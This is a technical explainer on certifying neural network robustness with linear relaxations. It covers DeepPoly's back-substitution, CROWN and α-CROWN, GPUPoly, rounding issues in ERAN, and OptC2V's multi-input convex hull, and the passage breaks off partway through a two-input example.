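# DeepPoly, kPoly, OptC2V and PRIMA: linear relaxations that capture dependencies between neurons

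## Certifying robustness with linear constraints

DeepPoly, kPoly, OptC2V and PRIMA are verification methods that try to prove that a trained neural network gives the same answer for every input in a small region around a given input. Researchers at ETH Zurich published DeepPoly and kPoly in 2019 and, with a colleague in the United States, PRIMA in 2021. A team from Google Research and three universities published OptC2V in 2020. All four methods bound the network's behaviour with linear inequalities, which are far easier to reason about than the network itself. They differ in which relationships between neurons the inequalities preserve.

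People want such proofs because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (Roth, 2021) shows a photograph of a giant panda that an image classifier labels "goldfish" after a small perturbation. A proof covers every attack within the region, whereas a network that withstands a developer's test attack may still misclassify inputs from a stronger one.

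### The certification problem

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values, z, computes a score for each class, and picks the class with the highest score. Hidden layers of neurons lie between the pixels and the scores. Each hidden neuron computes its pre-activation, x, which is a weighted sum of the values in the preceding layer plus a constant. It then applies an activation function to x to get its post-activation, y. The most common activation function in this literature is the ReLU, y = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output layer computes weighted sums but applies no activation function.

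Take an image with correct label t and choose a radius ε, the most that any pixel may change. The perturbation region then consists of all images whose every pixel lies within ε of its original value. To certify the image is to prove that

fₜ(z) − fᵢ(z) > 0 for every z in the region and every wrong class i,

where fₜ and fᵢ are the scores of the correct and the wrong class. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, pose this as a minimisation: find the smallest value that the score difference takes anywhere in the region, and check that it is positive. With ten classes there are nine differences to minimise.

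The region contains too many images to run the network on each one. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019), which introduced DeepPoly, gives the count for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so even two possible values per pixel make 2⁷⁸⁴ images.

### Why an exact answer is expensive

The weighted sums are linear, so they are easy to handle. Many ReLUs are also linear within the region, because y = x if the pre-activation x stays positive and y = 0 if it stays negative. The remaining ReLUs are unstable, meaning that their pre-activation can take either sign within the region, and an exact method has to consider both cases.

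Once the case for every unstable ReLU is fixed, the whole problem becomes a linear program (LP), which maximises or minimises a linear function under linear constraints. Standard solvers handle LPs well, and *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) builds a verifier on this fact. But each further unstable ReLU doubles the number of combinations, and 50 of them already give about 10¹⁵. When Ehlers's solver finds that a partial choice of cases is contradictory, it discards every combination that extends that choice. This pruning helps a great deal in practice but doesn't change the worst case. The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the size of the network. Salman and colleagues mention that Reluplex, an exact verifier from 2017, could take several hours on a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs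 and 300 neurons. Later exact verifiers use branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into cases and rules out as many as possible early.

### What a relaxation can prove

A verifier needs less computation if it gives up exactness and minimises the score difference over a relaxation instead of the true set of neuron values. A relaxation is a convex set that contains every combination of neuron values the network can produce on the region, and usually others as well. (A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.)

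Enlarging the set can lower the minimum but never raise it. So if the relaxed minimum is positive, the true minimum is too, and the image is certified. If the relaxed minimum is zero or negative, the result is inconclusive, because the point that attains it may be a combination of neuron values that no image in the region produces. Such verifiers are therefore sound, meaning they never certify an image that has a misclassified neighbour in the region, but incomplete, meaning they sometimes fail to certify an image that has none. Given enough time, a complete verifier finds either a proof or a counterexample.

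How often an incomplete verifier fails depends on how tight its relaxation is, meaning how little it adds to the true set. Rounding errors can make a verifier unsound even if its proof holds in exact arithmetic. The DeepPoly paper criticises two earlier verifiers for this, and DeepPoly's own calculations allow for rounding.

### The triangle relaxation

Suppose a verifier has a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u on the pre-activation x of an unstable ReLU. What is the smallest convex set that contains all possible pairs (x, y) with y = max(0, x)?

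Two lower limits follow directly from the definition of the maximum: y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. For the upper limit, draw the straight line between the two ends of the graph, the points (l, 0) and (u, u). It has slope u/(u − l), which gives

y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The DeepPoly paper proves that the line never goes below the graph. When x is negative, y is 0, and the right-hand side is at least 0 because x ≥ l. When x is zero or positive, y equals x, and the claim x(u − l) ≤ u(x − l) simplifies to −lx ≤ −lu, which holds because −l is positive and x ≤ u.

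The three inequalities enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). All three corners lie on the ReLU's graph, so any convex set that contains the graph must contain the triangle. The triangle is therefore the graph's convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, and no convex relaxation in x and y alone can be tighter. Ehlers used these constraints in 2017, and most later work starts from them.

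The triangle's size depends on l and u. With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper limit is y ≤ 0.5x + 1, so at x = 0, where the ReLU returns 0, the triangle reaches up to y = 1. With l = −1 and u = 1, it reaches only y = 0.5. Halving the interval in this way reduces the triangle's area, −lu/2, from 2 to 0.5, which is why verifiers put so much work into tight intermediate bounds, the lower and upper limits on hidden neurons.

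### One linear program for the whole network

To certify an image, a verifier can put the triangles of all neurons into a single LP. The LP has a variable for every pixel, every pre-activation and every post-activation, and it contains

- two inequalities per pixel, which keep the pixel within ε of its original value;
- an equation per neuron, which sets its pre-activation to the weighted sum of the preceding layer plus the constant;
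- an equation per stable ReLU, either y = x or y = 0;
- the three triangle inequalities for each unstable ReLU.

For each wrong class, the verifier solves one LP that minimises the correct class's score minus that wrong class's score. If all the minima are positive, the verifier has certified the image. The LP stays manageable because the number of variables and constraints grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, as Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) note in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, the paper that introduced OptC2V.

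Constructing the triangles requires intermediate bounds. Ehlers obtains initial ones by interval arithmetic, which propagates the lowest and highest possible values through the network layer by layer. He then tightens them by using the LP to minimise and maximise each neuron's value, and can repeat the round with the resulting smaller triangles. Each round takes two LPs per neuron, and Salman and colleagues note that practical networks can have millions of neurons. A common compromise, which Roth describes, is to compute the intermediate bounds with a faster, looser method and solve only the final LPs exactly. Looseness accumulates across layers because wide bounds in an early layer produce large triangles, which make the next layer's bounds wider still.

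The LP can fail to prove a true property, as a very small network shows. Let the "image" be one pixel z with original value 0 and ε = 1, so that z lies in [−1, 1]. Two hidden neurons both have pre-activation z, their post-activations are y₁ and y₂, and the score difference is 0.3 + y₂ − y₁. In the real network y₁ and y₂ are always equal, so the difference is always 0.3 and the classification never changes. But the LP has a separate triangle for each neuron. At z = 0 each triangle contains every value from 0 to 0.5, so the solver can set y₁ to 0.5 and y₂ to 0. This gives a minimum score difference of −0.2, so the verifier cannot certify the image.

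### The single-neuron barrier

The failure comes from relaxing each neuron by itself. Better intermediate bounds would not help here, since [−1, 1] is already the exact range of both neurons, and the triangle is already the tightest convex relaxation of a single neuron.

Salman and colleagues turned this observation into a general limit. They showed that a large family of verifiers, including some that had looked quite different, all relax each activation separately as a function of its scalar input. No verifier in this family can obtain a better bound than one that uses the convex hull of every activation and the best intermediate bounds obtainable in the same way. For ReLU networks, this best verifier solves the triangle LP and also uses LPs to compute the intermediate bounds. Salman and colleagues called the limit the "convex relaxation barrier". It is called the single-neuron barrier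 below, which is more specific.

A verifier can also work on the dual problem, where it attaches a multiplier to each constraint and searches for the multipliers that give the best lower bound. Some earlier verifiers took the dual of the original problem without relaxing it first. Salman and colleagues proved that, for ReLU and the other common activation functions, the best bound from that dual equals the best bound from relaxing each neuron separately to its convex hull. In their experiments, this bound was still far from the exact answer on many networks.

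The barrier does not apply to all convex relaxations, so the word "convex" in its original name can mislead. Salman and colleagues suggest several ways to get past it: account for interactions between the neurons of a layer, relax a ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, or split unstable neurons into cases.

### Three dependencies that separate treatment can lose

The crudest verifiers ignore even the dependency of neurons on earlier layers. Let two pixels z₁ and z₂ lie in [−1, 1], and let two hidden neurons compute z₁ + z₂ + 2 and z₁ − z₂ + 2. Both lie in [0, 4], so their ReLUs are stable. A neuron in the next layer that adds them receives 2z₁ + 4, which lies in [2, 6]. Interval arithmetic uses only the two separate ranges and returns [0, 8]. DeepPoly keeps the dependency by bounding each neuron with linear expressions in earlier neurons, which it can trace back to the pixels,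 and here it returns [2, 6]. The triangle LP also keeps the dependency, through its equations for the weighted sums. DeepPoly is therefore a large improvement on intervals but is still subject to the single-neuron barrier.

A neuron's output also depends on its individual inputs, but the triangle relaxation uses only their weighted sum. For example, suppose y = max(0, z₁ + z₂), with both inputs again in [−1, 1]. The pre-activation lies in [−2, 2], and when the inputs sum to 0, the triangle allows values of y up to 1. At z₁ = 1, z₂ = −1, the ReLU returns 0. This point is a corner of the square of possible inputs, so it is not an average of other points in the square, and the convex hull over both inputs and y contains only y = 0 there. The triangle's upper bound at that corner is therefore too high by 1. OptC2V keeps the dependency on individual inputs by relaxing the weighted sum and the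 ReLU as one function of all the inputs.

The remaining loss of precision is the one in the one-pixel network above, where the relaxation let two neurons in the same layer vary independently although they shared an input. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) explains that relaxing a layer neuron by neuron gives the Cartesian product of the triangles, in which any point of one triangle can be paired with any point of another. Relaxing both neurons together, using the fact that their pre-activations are equal, would force y₁ = y₂, and the LP would return the correct minimum of 0.3. OptC2V would not help with this network because each neuron has a single input, so the relaxation over all inputs is the triangle again.

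Relaxing an entire layer jointly would preserve all the dependencies between its neurons, but it is computationally infeasible. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues explain in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, which introduced kPoly, that for n unstable ReLUs a joint relaxation requires taking the convex hull of 2ⁿ pieces, one for each combination of active and inactive ReLUs. kPoly jointly relaxes small groups of ReLUs within a layer, so it keeps only the dependencies within each group. PRIMA does this for many more groups, which may overlap, and extends the method to other activation functions.

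### With and without an LP solver

DeepPoly uses linear constraints but never calls an LP solver. For each unstable ReLU, it keeps the triangle's upper line and only one of the two lower lines, either y ≥ 0 or y ≥ x. With one line above and one below, the verifier can bound an expression from below by substitution, working backward layer by layer. It replaces each neuron with its lower line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and its upper line if the coefficient is negative. When only pixels remain, it sets each pixel to the end of its interval that makes the expression smallest. If DeepPoly kept both lower lines, each substitution could go two ways, and the DeepPoly paper shows that the number of resulting expressions would grow exponentially. DeepPoly gains speed but can lose some tightness, since its result is at best as tight as the triangle LP's given the same intermediate bounds.

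kPoly, OptC2V and PRIMA start from an LP and add constraints to it. kPoly and PRIMA first run a fast verifier such as DeepPoly to bound the inputs of each neuron group, then compute joint inequalities for the group and put them into the LP. OptC2V faces a different difficulty, because the full description of one neuron's relaxation can require exponentially many inequalities. It therefore solves the LP, looks for inequalities that the current solution violates, adds those, and solves again. All the added inequalities hold for every combination of values that the real network can produce on the region. They remove only spurious points from the LP, so its minimum may rise but cannot fall, and a positive minimum remains a proof.

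## How DeepPoly traces linear bounds back to the input

DeepPoly goes through the network once, from the pixels to the class scores, and computes each neuron's bounds from those of earlier neurons. Singh and colleagues describe it as an abstract domain, which in program analysis means a fixed format for describing sets of possible values. DeepPoly allows two linear constraints per variable, while the most general format allows any number between any variables, and that number can grow exponentially on a network.

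### What DeepPoly stores

DeepPoly treats a neuron's pre-activation and post-activation as separate variables. It numbers all the variables x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, starting with the pixels, and stores four items for each variable xⱼ:

- a linear expression lowⱼ in earlier variables, with xⱼ ≥ lowⱼ;
- a linear expression upⱼ in earlier variables, with xⱼ ≤ upⱼ;
- a number lⱼ, with xⱼ ≥ lⱼ;
- a number uⱼ, with xⱼ ≤ uⱼ.

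The numbers are the neuron's intermediate bounds. For a pre-activation, lowⱼ and upⱼ both equal the weighted sum, so these constraints are exact. The constraints are approximate only at the activation functions.

DeepPoly also requires the interval from lⱼ to uⱼ to contain every value that the linear constraints allow, including spurious ones. The comparison with interval arithmetic below shows a drawback of this requirement.

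### The ReLU rule

For a stable ReLU, DeepPoly stores the exact equation. For an unstable ReLU with pre-activation x in [l, u] and post-activation y, it stores the triangle's upper line and one lower line, y ≥ λx.

Any λ between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, since λx is at most 0 when x is negative and at most x when x is positive. DeepPoly considers only λ = 0 and λ = 1, and picks the one that leaves less area below the upper line. The area is u(u − l)/2 for λ = 0 and −l(u − l)/2 for λ = 1, so DeepPoly uses y ≥ 0 if u ≤ −l, and y ≥ x otherwise. For a pre-activation between −1 and 3, the areas are 6 and 2, so it uses y ≥ x. The full triangle, which uses both lower bounds, would have an area of 1.5.

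DeepPoly stores only one lower line per ReLU because storing both, which would give the full triangle, makes the number of bounds grow exponentially. Suppose x₇ = x₅ + x₆, where x₅ and x₆ are the outputs of unstable ReLUs with inputs x₃ and x₄. Each output has two lower bounds, 0 and its input. Adding them in every combination gives four lower bounds for x₇: 0, x₃, x₄ and x₃ + x₄. In general, a weighted sum of such outputs with p positive and q negative weights has 2ᵖ lower bounds from the positive weights and 2^q upper bounds from the negative ones. A hundred positive weights would give about 10³⁰ expressions in one layer. An LP solver can handle both lines because it never writes out the combinations.

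### Back-substitution

To find the lower bound l of a pre-activation, DeepPoly starts from its weighted sum, v + Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ, and replaces each variable with one of its stored expressions:

v + Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ ≥ v + Σⱼ [max(0, wⱼ)·lowⱼ + min(0, wⱼ)·upⱼ].

To compute the lower bound, DeepPoly replaces each neuron with its lower expression lowⱼ if its weight is positive and with its upper expression upⱼ if its weight is negative. It then collects the terms and repeats the step until it reaches the pixels, whose stored expressions are numbers. For the upper bound u, it swaps lowⱼ and upⱼ.

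Collecting the terms lets the contributions of an earlier neuron cancel if they reach a later neuron along several paths.

If every layer has at most n neurons, a substitution step replaces up to n variables with expressions of up to n terms each, which takes O(n²) operations. Bounding a neuron behind L layers therefore takes O(n²L) operations, and since there are up to nL neurons, the whole analysis takes O(n³L²). Doubling the width of the network makes the analysis take up to eight times as long, and doubling the depth up to four times as long. DeepPoly can process the neurons of one layer in parallel because their bounds depend only on earlier layers. A user can also save time by stopping the substitution at a hidden layer and inserting the stored numerical bounds there, but this usually gives looser bounds.

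### A worked example

Singh and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has two pixels, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and two class scores. Both pixels can take any value from −1 to 1. The task is to prove that the score x₁₁ always exceeds the score x₁₂. DeepPoly stores the following:

| Variable | Definition | Linear lower bound | Linear upper bound | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
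| x₁ | pixel | −1 | 1 | [−1, 1] |
| x₂ | pixel | −1 | 1 | [−1, 1] |
| x₃ | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | [−2, 2] |
| x₄ | x₁ − x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | [−2, 2] |
| x₅ | max(0, x₃) | 0 | 0.5x₃ + 1 | [0, 2] |
| x₆ | max(0, x₄) | 0 | 0.5x₄ + 1 | [0, 2] |
| x₇ | x₅ + x₆ | x₅ + x₆ | x₅ + x₆ | [0, 3] |
| x₈ | x₅ − x₆ | x₅ − x₆ | x₅ − x₆ | [−2, 2] |
| x₉ | max(0, x₇) | x₇ | x₇ | [0, 3] |
| x₁₀ | max(0, x₈) | 0 | 0.5x₈ + 1 | [0, 2] |
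| x₁₁ | x₉ + x₁₀ + 1 | x₉ + x₁₀ + 1 | x₉ + x₁₀ + 1 | [1, 5.5] |
| x₁₂ | x₁₀ | x₁₀ | x₁₀ | [0, 2] |

In the first hidden layer, x₃ and x₄ both range from −2 to 2, so both ReLUs are unstable. The two possible lower lines give relaxations of equal area, in which case DeepPoly uses λ = 0.

The upper bound of x₇ is the first place where back-substitution helps:

x₇ = x₅ + x₆
≤ (0.5x₃ + 1) + (0.5x₄ + 1)
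= 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 2
= x₁ + 2
≤ 3.

The pixel x₂ raises one of the two neurons and lowers the other, so it cancels when DeepPoly collects the terms. Interval arithmetic adds the separate maxima of x₅ and x₆ and gets 4. The true maximum is 2, which the network reaches whenever x₁ = 1, so DeepPoly's bound is still loose.

The lower bound of x₇ is 0 because x₅ and x₆ both have the lower expression 0. The ReLU that produces x₉ is therefore stable, and DeepPoly stores x₉ = x₇.

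For x₈ = x₅ − x₆, the signs of the weights matter. The upper bound uses the upper expression of x₅ and the lower expression of x₆:

x₈ ≤ (0.5x₃ + 1) − 0 = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 2.

The lower bound uses the opposite ones:

x₈ ≥ 0 − (0.5x₄ + 1) = −0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1 ≥ −2.

So the ReLU that produces x₁₀ is unstable, again with equal areas, and DeepPoly stores 0 ≤ x₁₀ ≤ 0.5x₈ + 1.

The upper bound of the first score takes the longest chain of substitutions:

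x₁₁ = x₉ + x₁₀ + 1
≤ x₇ + 0.5x₈ + 2
= 1.5x₅ + 0.5x₆ + 2
≤ 0.75x₃ + 0.25x₄ + 4
= x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 4
≤ 5.5.

Its lower bound is 1, and the second score lies between 0 and 2.

These separate ranges do not settle the question. Subtracting the largest x₁₂ from the smallest x₁₁ gives 1 − 2 = −1, which would leave room for a misclassification. But that calculation sets x₁₀ to 0 in one score and to 2 in the other. DeepPoly instead creates a new variable for the difference and applies back-substitution to it:

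x₁₁ − x₁₂ = (x₉ + x₁₀ + 1) − x₁₀
= x₉ + 1
= x₇ + 1
= x₅ + x₆ + 1
≥ 1.

Since x₁₀ has cancelled, its loose relaxation does not affect the bound. The difference is at least 1, so DeepPoly certifies the image. The bound is exact here because the true difference is 1 when both pixels are 0.

### Sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling

The back-substitution formula needs only one line below each activation function and one above, so DeepPoly isn't restricted to ReLUs. Sigmoid and tanh, two other common activation functions, are S-shaped. Their slope increases until the input reaches 0 and decreases afterwards, so on any interval it is smallest at one of the ends.

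Let g be the function and s the smaller of its slopes at l and u. The slope of g is at least s everywhere in the interval, so a line that starts on the curve at l and rises with slope s stays on or below the curve. This gives the lower bound g(l) + s(x − l). The upper bound, g(u) + s(x − u), has the same slope and meets the curve at u.

DeepPoly uses a tighter bound when the whole interval lies on one side of 0. On the positive side, the curve bends downward and stays above the straight line between its end points, so DeepPoly uses that line as the lower bound. On the negative side, it uses the line as the upper bound.

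These rules can be quite loose on intervals that contain 0. For tanh on the interval [−1, 1], s is about 0.42. At x = 0, the two lines are at about −0.34 and 0.34, while tanh(0) = 0.

Max-pooling returns the largest of several inputs. If one input's lower bound exceeds the upper bounds of all the others, DeepPoly stores that the output equals this input. Otherwise, it uses the input with the largest lower bound as the output's lower expression. The output's upper bound is then a constant, the largest of the inputs' upper bounds, so it doesn't express how the output depends on earlier neurons.

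### Results against an earlier verifier

Singh and colleagues compared DeepPoly mainly with DeepZ, a verifier published in 2018 by members of the same group. DeepZ also encloses each unstable ReLU between two lines, but its lines must be parallel. For a pre-activation between −1 and 3, the area between DeepZ's lines is 3, compared with 2 for DeepPoly.

The researchers took the first 100 MNIST test images, dropped those the network misclassified, and counted how many of the rest each verifier could certify. On a fully connected network with nine hidden layers and 1,810 hidden units, at ε = 0.01, DeepPoly certified 69% and DeepZ 46%. On a network with four hidden layers and 4,106 hidden units, DeepPoly certified 79% and DeepZ 58%. DeepPoly was also faster, by a factor of up to 4 on the first network and up to 2.5 on the second. The gap in certified images was largest for S-shaped activations.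 On a tanh network at ε = 0.015, DeepPoly certified 94% and DeepZ 1%.

Results on convolutional networks were more mixed. Singh and colleagues tested one with 34,688 hidden units, trained with DiffAI, a method that makes networks easier to certify. At ε = 0.3, DeepPoly certified 43% and DeepZ 37%, but DeepPoly took 88 seconds per image on average and DeepZ took 17. At ε = 0.2, DeepZ was slightly ahead, with 79% against 78%, so the paper's statement that DeepPoly was always more precise than its competitors is not quite right. A smaller area at each neuron tends to give a better bound on the final score difference, but doesn't guarantee one.

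The same paper applied DeepPoly to rotated images. A rotation changes many pixels in a coordinated way, which separate intervals for the pixels describe badly. One test covered every rotation of an image of the digit 3 from −45 to 65 degrees, after a change of up to 0.001 to each pixel. A single box of pixel intervals for the whole range was too loose, so the researchers split the range into 220 slices of half a degree, computed a tight box for each, and ran DeepPoly on every box. The verification succeeded and took about eight minutes.

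### CROWN

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, an almost identical method, two months before DeepPoly was published. CROWN also keeps one lower and one upper line per neuron and substitutes backward to the input. For ReLUs, it uses the same upper line and chooses a slope of 0 or 1 for the lower line by the same area criterion. Its total running time is also O(n³L²). Later papers often treat CROWN and DeepPoly as one method.

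For ReLUs, the two rules differ only when u = −l, where lower lines of slope 0 and slope 1 give relaxations of equal area. DeepPoly then uses slope 0 and CROWN uses slope 1. Such ties should be rare in a trained network, but the two-pixel example has many. With CROWN's choice, the lower expressions of x₅ and x₆ are x₃ and x₄, so the lower bound of x₇ becomes x₃ + x₄ = 2x₁ ≥ −2. The computed range of x₇ is then −2 to 3, so the ReLU after it counts as unstable, and CROWN gives it the lower line x₉ ≥ x₇. The score difference x₉ + 1 then has a lower bound of only −1, so the proof fails.

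The methods differ more for S-shaped functions. On an interval that contains 0, CROWN's upper line starts at the curve's left end point and touches the curve further right, at a point that CROWN finds by binary search. For tanh between −1 and 1, this line is much tighter than DeepPoly's at x = 0, with a height of about 0.05 compared with 0.34. It is looser at x = 1, where it reaches about 0.87 and DeepPoly's line meets the curve at 0.76. DeepPoly's lines stay between g(l) and g(u), as its format requires.

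CROWN also covers other perturbation regions, such as all images within a given Euclidean distance of the original. After the last substitution, the bound is a linear function of the pixels, so its minimum over such a region has a simple formula. Zhang and colleagues used binary search to find the largest radius ε that CROWN could certify for each image. They compared CROWN with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that uses parallel lines. Singh and colleagues found Fast-Lin to be exactly as precise as DeepZ on fully connected ReLU networks. Over 100 random test images, the average certified radius on a four-layer MNIST network was 0.00997 for CROWN and 0.00823 for Fast-Lin, an improvement of 21%. The improvement was 26% on a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. CROWN took roughly twice as long to run as Fast-Lin.

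### Optimising the lower slopes

The best lower slope depends on the expression that the verifier wants to bound, and the area rule ignores that expression. The one-pixel network from the previous section shows the effect. Its pixel z lies in [−1, 1], both hidden neurons compute max(0, z), and the score difference is 0.3 + y₂ − y₁. Back-substitution replaces y₁ with its upper line, 0.5z + 0.5, and y₂ with its lower line, λz:

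0.3 + y₂ − y₁ ≥ −0.2 + (λ − 0.5)z.

The minimum over z is −0.2 − |λ − 0.5|. DeepPoly and CROWN consider only λ = 0 and λ = 1, which both give a bound of −0.7. Setting λ = 0.5 gives −0.2, the same bound as the triangle LP.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, turned the slopes into parameters and optimised them. Their method is now known as α-CROWN, after the symbol α that they use for the slopes. It works as follows:

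1. Choose starting slopes with a fast rule and compute a lower bound on the score difference by back-substitution.
2. Compute the gradient of this bound with respect to every slope, as in neural network training.
3. Move the slopes in the direction that raises the bound, and reset any slope that leaves the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest end.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, or stop once the bound is positive.

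Every choice of slopes in this range gives a valid bound, so the optimisation can stop at any point without becoming unsound. If it misses the best slopes, the bound is looser than it could be.

If the intermediate bounds stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as the triangle LP, which follows from the duality results of Salman and colleagues. But the intermediate bounds also come from back-substitution and depend on the slopes in earlier layers. Xu and colleagues optimise these bounds too, which an LP solver cannot do, because the triangle constraints would no longer be linear if l and u were variables. In the case they plot, the LP bound is much tighter than the unoptimised bound, but the optimised bound soon becomes tighter than both. A new LP built from the improved intermediate bounds is slightly tighter still. These improvements do not overcome the single-neuron barrier, since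 α-CROWN still relaxes each ReLU separately.

Xu and colleagues measured the benefit of optimising the slopes inside a complete verifier that uses branch-and-bound. On a CIFAR-10 network with 3,172 ReLUs, the easier test properties took an average of 587 seconds with rule-based slopes and 12 seconds with optimised ones, with the rest of the algorithm unchanged. For the hardest properties, the average fell from 3,014 seconds to 634. Back-substitution consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) perform quickly, so Xu and colleagues estimate that even with optimisation it can be ten to a hundred times faster than solving an LP.

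α-CROWN remains in use. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes it as the incomplete stage of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that turns to branch-and-bound when α-CROWN's bounds are inconclusive.

### Where interval arithmetic is tighter

Back-substitution usually gives tighter bounds than interval arithmetic, but it can give looser ones for a single neuron. For a ReLU with output y and a pre-activation x between −1 and 3, DeepPoly uses the lower line y ≥ x, whose smallest value is −1, so it bounds y between −1 and 3. Interval arithmetic applies the ReLU to both ends and gets 0 to 3.

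DeepPoly can't replace the −1 with 0, because its linear constraints allow negative values of y and the stored interval has to contain them. The loose bound can also affect later layers. Suppose a neuron in the next layer has y as its pre-activation. Its ReLU is stable because y is never negative, and interval arithmetic is enough to prove this. But back-substitution again gives a lower bound of −1, so DeepPoly treats the ReLU as unstable.

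GPUPoly, which Serre, Müller and colleagues presented in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020), uses interval arithmetic to save time. Serre and colleagues point out that intervals are exact on ReLUs and approximate on weighted sums, while the reverse is true of DeepPoly. Intervals also take much less computation, at O(n²L) for the whole network. GPUPoly therefore computes intervals first. If a ReLU is stable under these intervals, its linear constraints are exact anyway, so GPUPoly can skip the slow back-substitution for that neuron.

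Serre and colleagues report that GPUPoly is as precise as DeepPoly and significantly faster on most networks. They found no speed-up from the hybrid approach on networks trained against adversarial examples with projected gradient descent. GPUPoly can handle networks with up to about a million neurons, more than ten times as many as the largest network in the DeepPoly paper has.

### Rounding errors and the ERAN software

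The proofs so far assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 1 and 2⁻²⁴ are both representable, but their sum is not. Adding 2⁻²⁴ to 1 and then subtracting 1 gives 0, whereas subtracting 1 from 1 and then adding 2⁻²⁴ gives 2⁻²⁴. A network's scores can therefore depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. A sound verifier has to allow for rounding in both the network's calculations and its own.

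DeepPoly stores each coefficient as a small interval that contains the exact value, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up in every operation. During back-substitution, the coefficient's sign determines whether DeepPoly inserts the neuron's lower or upper expression. If the interval has no definite sign, as with [−10⁻⁹, 10⁻⁹], DeepPoly inserts the neuron's numerical range instead. Rounding can also put the upper line of a sigmoid or tanh below the curve, which Singh and colleagues say happens often for small perturbations. When DeepPoly detects this, it uses the interval from g(l) to g(u) instead.

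How much these precautions reduce certified accuracy depends on the number format. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) compared GPUPoly with the paper's own competing verifier and found that, at 64-bit precision, GPUPoly certified exactly the same images as it would in exact arithmetic. At 32-bit precision, DeepPoly lost much of its certified accuracy, even though the comparison underestimated GPUPoly's rounding errors. On CIFAR-10, this loss cancelled the advantage of DeepPoly's tighter relaxation.

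DeepPoly and GPUPoly are both part of ERAN, the open-source ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks. ERAN also contains DeepZ and two methods that refine the fast analyses with an LP solver. RefineZono builds on DeepZ, while RefinePoly builds on DeepPoly and adds PRIMA's multi-neuron constraints. When ERAN cannot certify an image, it searches for an adversarial example and reports a failure if it finds none.

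ETH Zurich describes ERAN as sound under floating-point arithmetic, except for the solver in RefineZono and RefinePoly. The exception covers both linear programs (LPs) and mixed-integer programs, which are LPs in which some variables must be whole numbers. If the solver returns a minimum slightly too high, ERAN could certify an image whose true minimum is just below zero. The tighter LP-based results therefore have a weaker guarantee than DeepPoly's.

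## How OptC2V bounds one neuron over all its inputs

The triangle relaxation bounds a ReLU's output in terms of the pre-activation alone, which loses the output's dependency on the individual inputs. To avoid this, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues drop the pre-activation variable from their relaxation and bound the output directly in terms of the neuron's inputs.

Let a neuron have inputs x₁, …, xₙ, weights w₁, …, wₙ and constant b, so that its output is

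y = max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

Here x stands for the neuron's inputs, not its pre-activation as before. Each input xᵢ lies between known bounds Lᵢ and Uᵢ, so the input vector lies in a box. In the first hidden layer, the inputs are pixels and the box is the perturbation region. In later layers, the bounds follow from the intermediate bounds of the preceding neurons. The relaxation is the convex hull of all points (x₁, …, xₙ, y) that the neuron can produce on this box.

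This hull has the same lower bounds as the triangle, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. The improvement comes entirely from the upper side, where many inequalities replace the triangle's single line.

### The theorem

For each input, let pᵢ be the end of its interval that makes wᵢxᵢ smallest, and qᵢ the end that makes it largest. So pᵢ = Lᵢ and qᵢ = Uᵢ if the weight is positive, and the other way round if it is negative. For any set I of inputs, define

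ℓ(I) = b + (sum of wᵢpᵢ over the inputs in I) + (sum of wᵢqᵢ over all other inputs).

This is the pre-activation when the inputs in I are at their low ends and the rest are at their high ends. When I is empty, it is the largest pre-activation on the box, and when I contains every input, it is the smallest. If the smallest is at least 0 or the largest is negative, the ReLU is stable and its output is exactly linear.

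For the remaining case, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues proved in their Theorem 1 that the convex hull consists of all points in the box that satisfy the two lower limits and

y ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − pᵢ) + ℓ(I) · (x_h − p_h)/(q_h − p_h),

where the sum runs over the inputs i in I. There is one such inequality for every pair of a set I and a further input h with ℓ(I) ≥ 0 and ℓ(I ∪ {h}) < 0. Inputs with weight 0 play no part.

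The formula is easier to understand as a walk along the edges of the box. Start at the corner where every input is at its low end, so the pre-activation is negative and y = 0. Then raise the inputs to their high ends one at a time:

1. Raise all inputs outside I except h. The pre-activation is now ℓ(I ∪ {h}), which is still negative, so y is still 0. These inputs don't appear in the inequality.
2. Raise h. The pre-activation becomes ℓ(I), so y rises from 0 to ℓ(I). This is the last term of the formula.
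3. Raise the inputs in I. The ReLU is now active, so each of them adds its full weighted change to y. This is the sum in the formula.

The inequality is the plane that passes through the neuron's true output at every corner on this walk.

### An example with two inputs

Take y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), with both inputs between 0 and 1. All low ends are 0 and all high ends are 1, so

- ℓ(∅) = 1,
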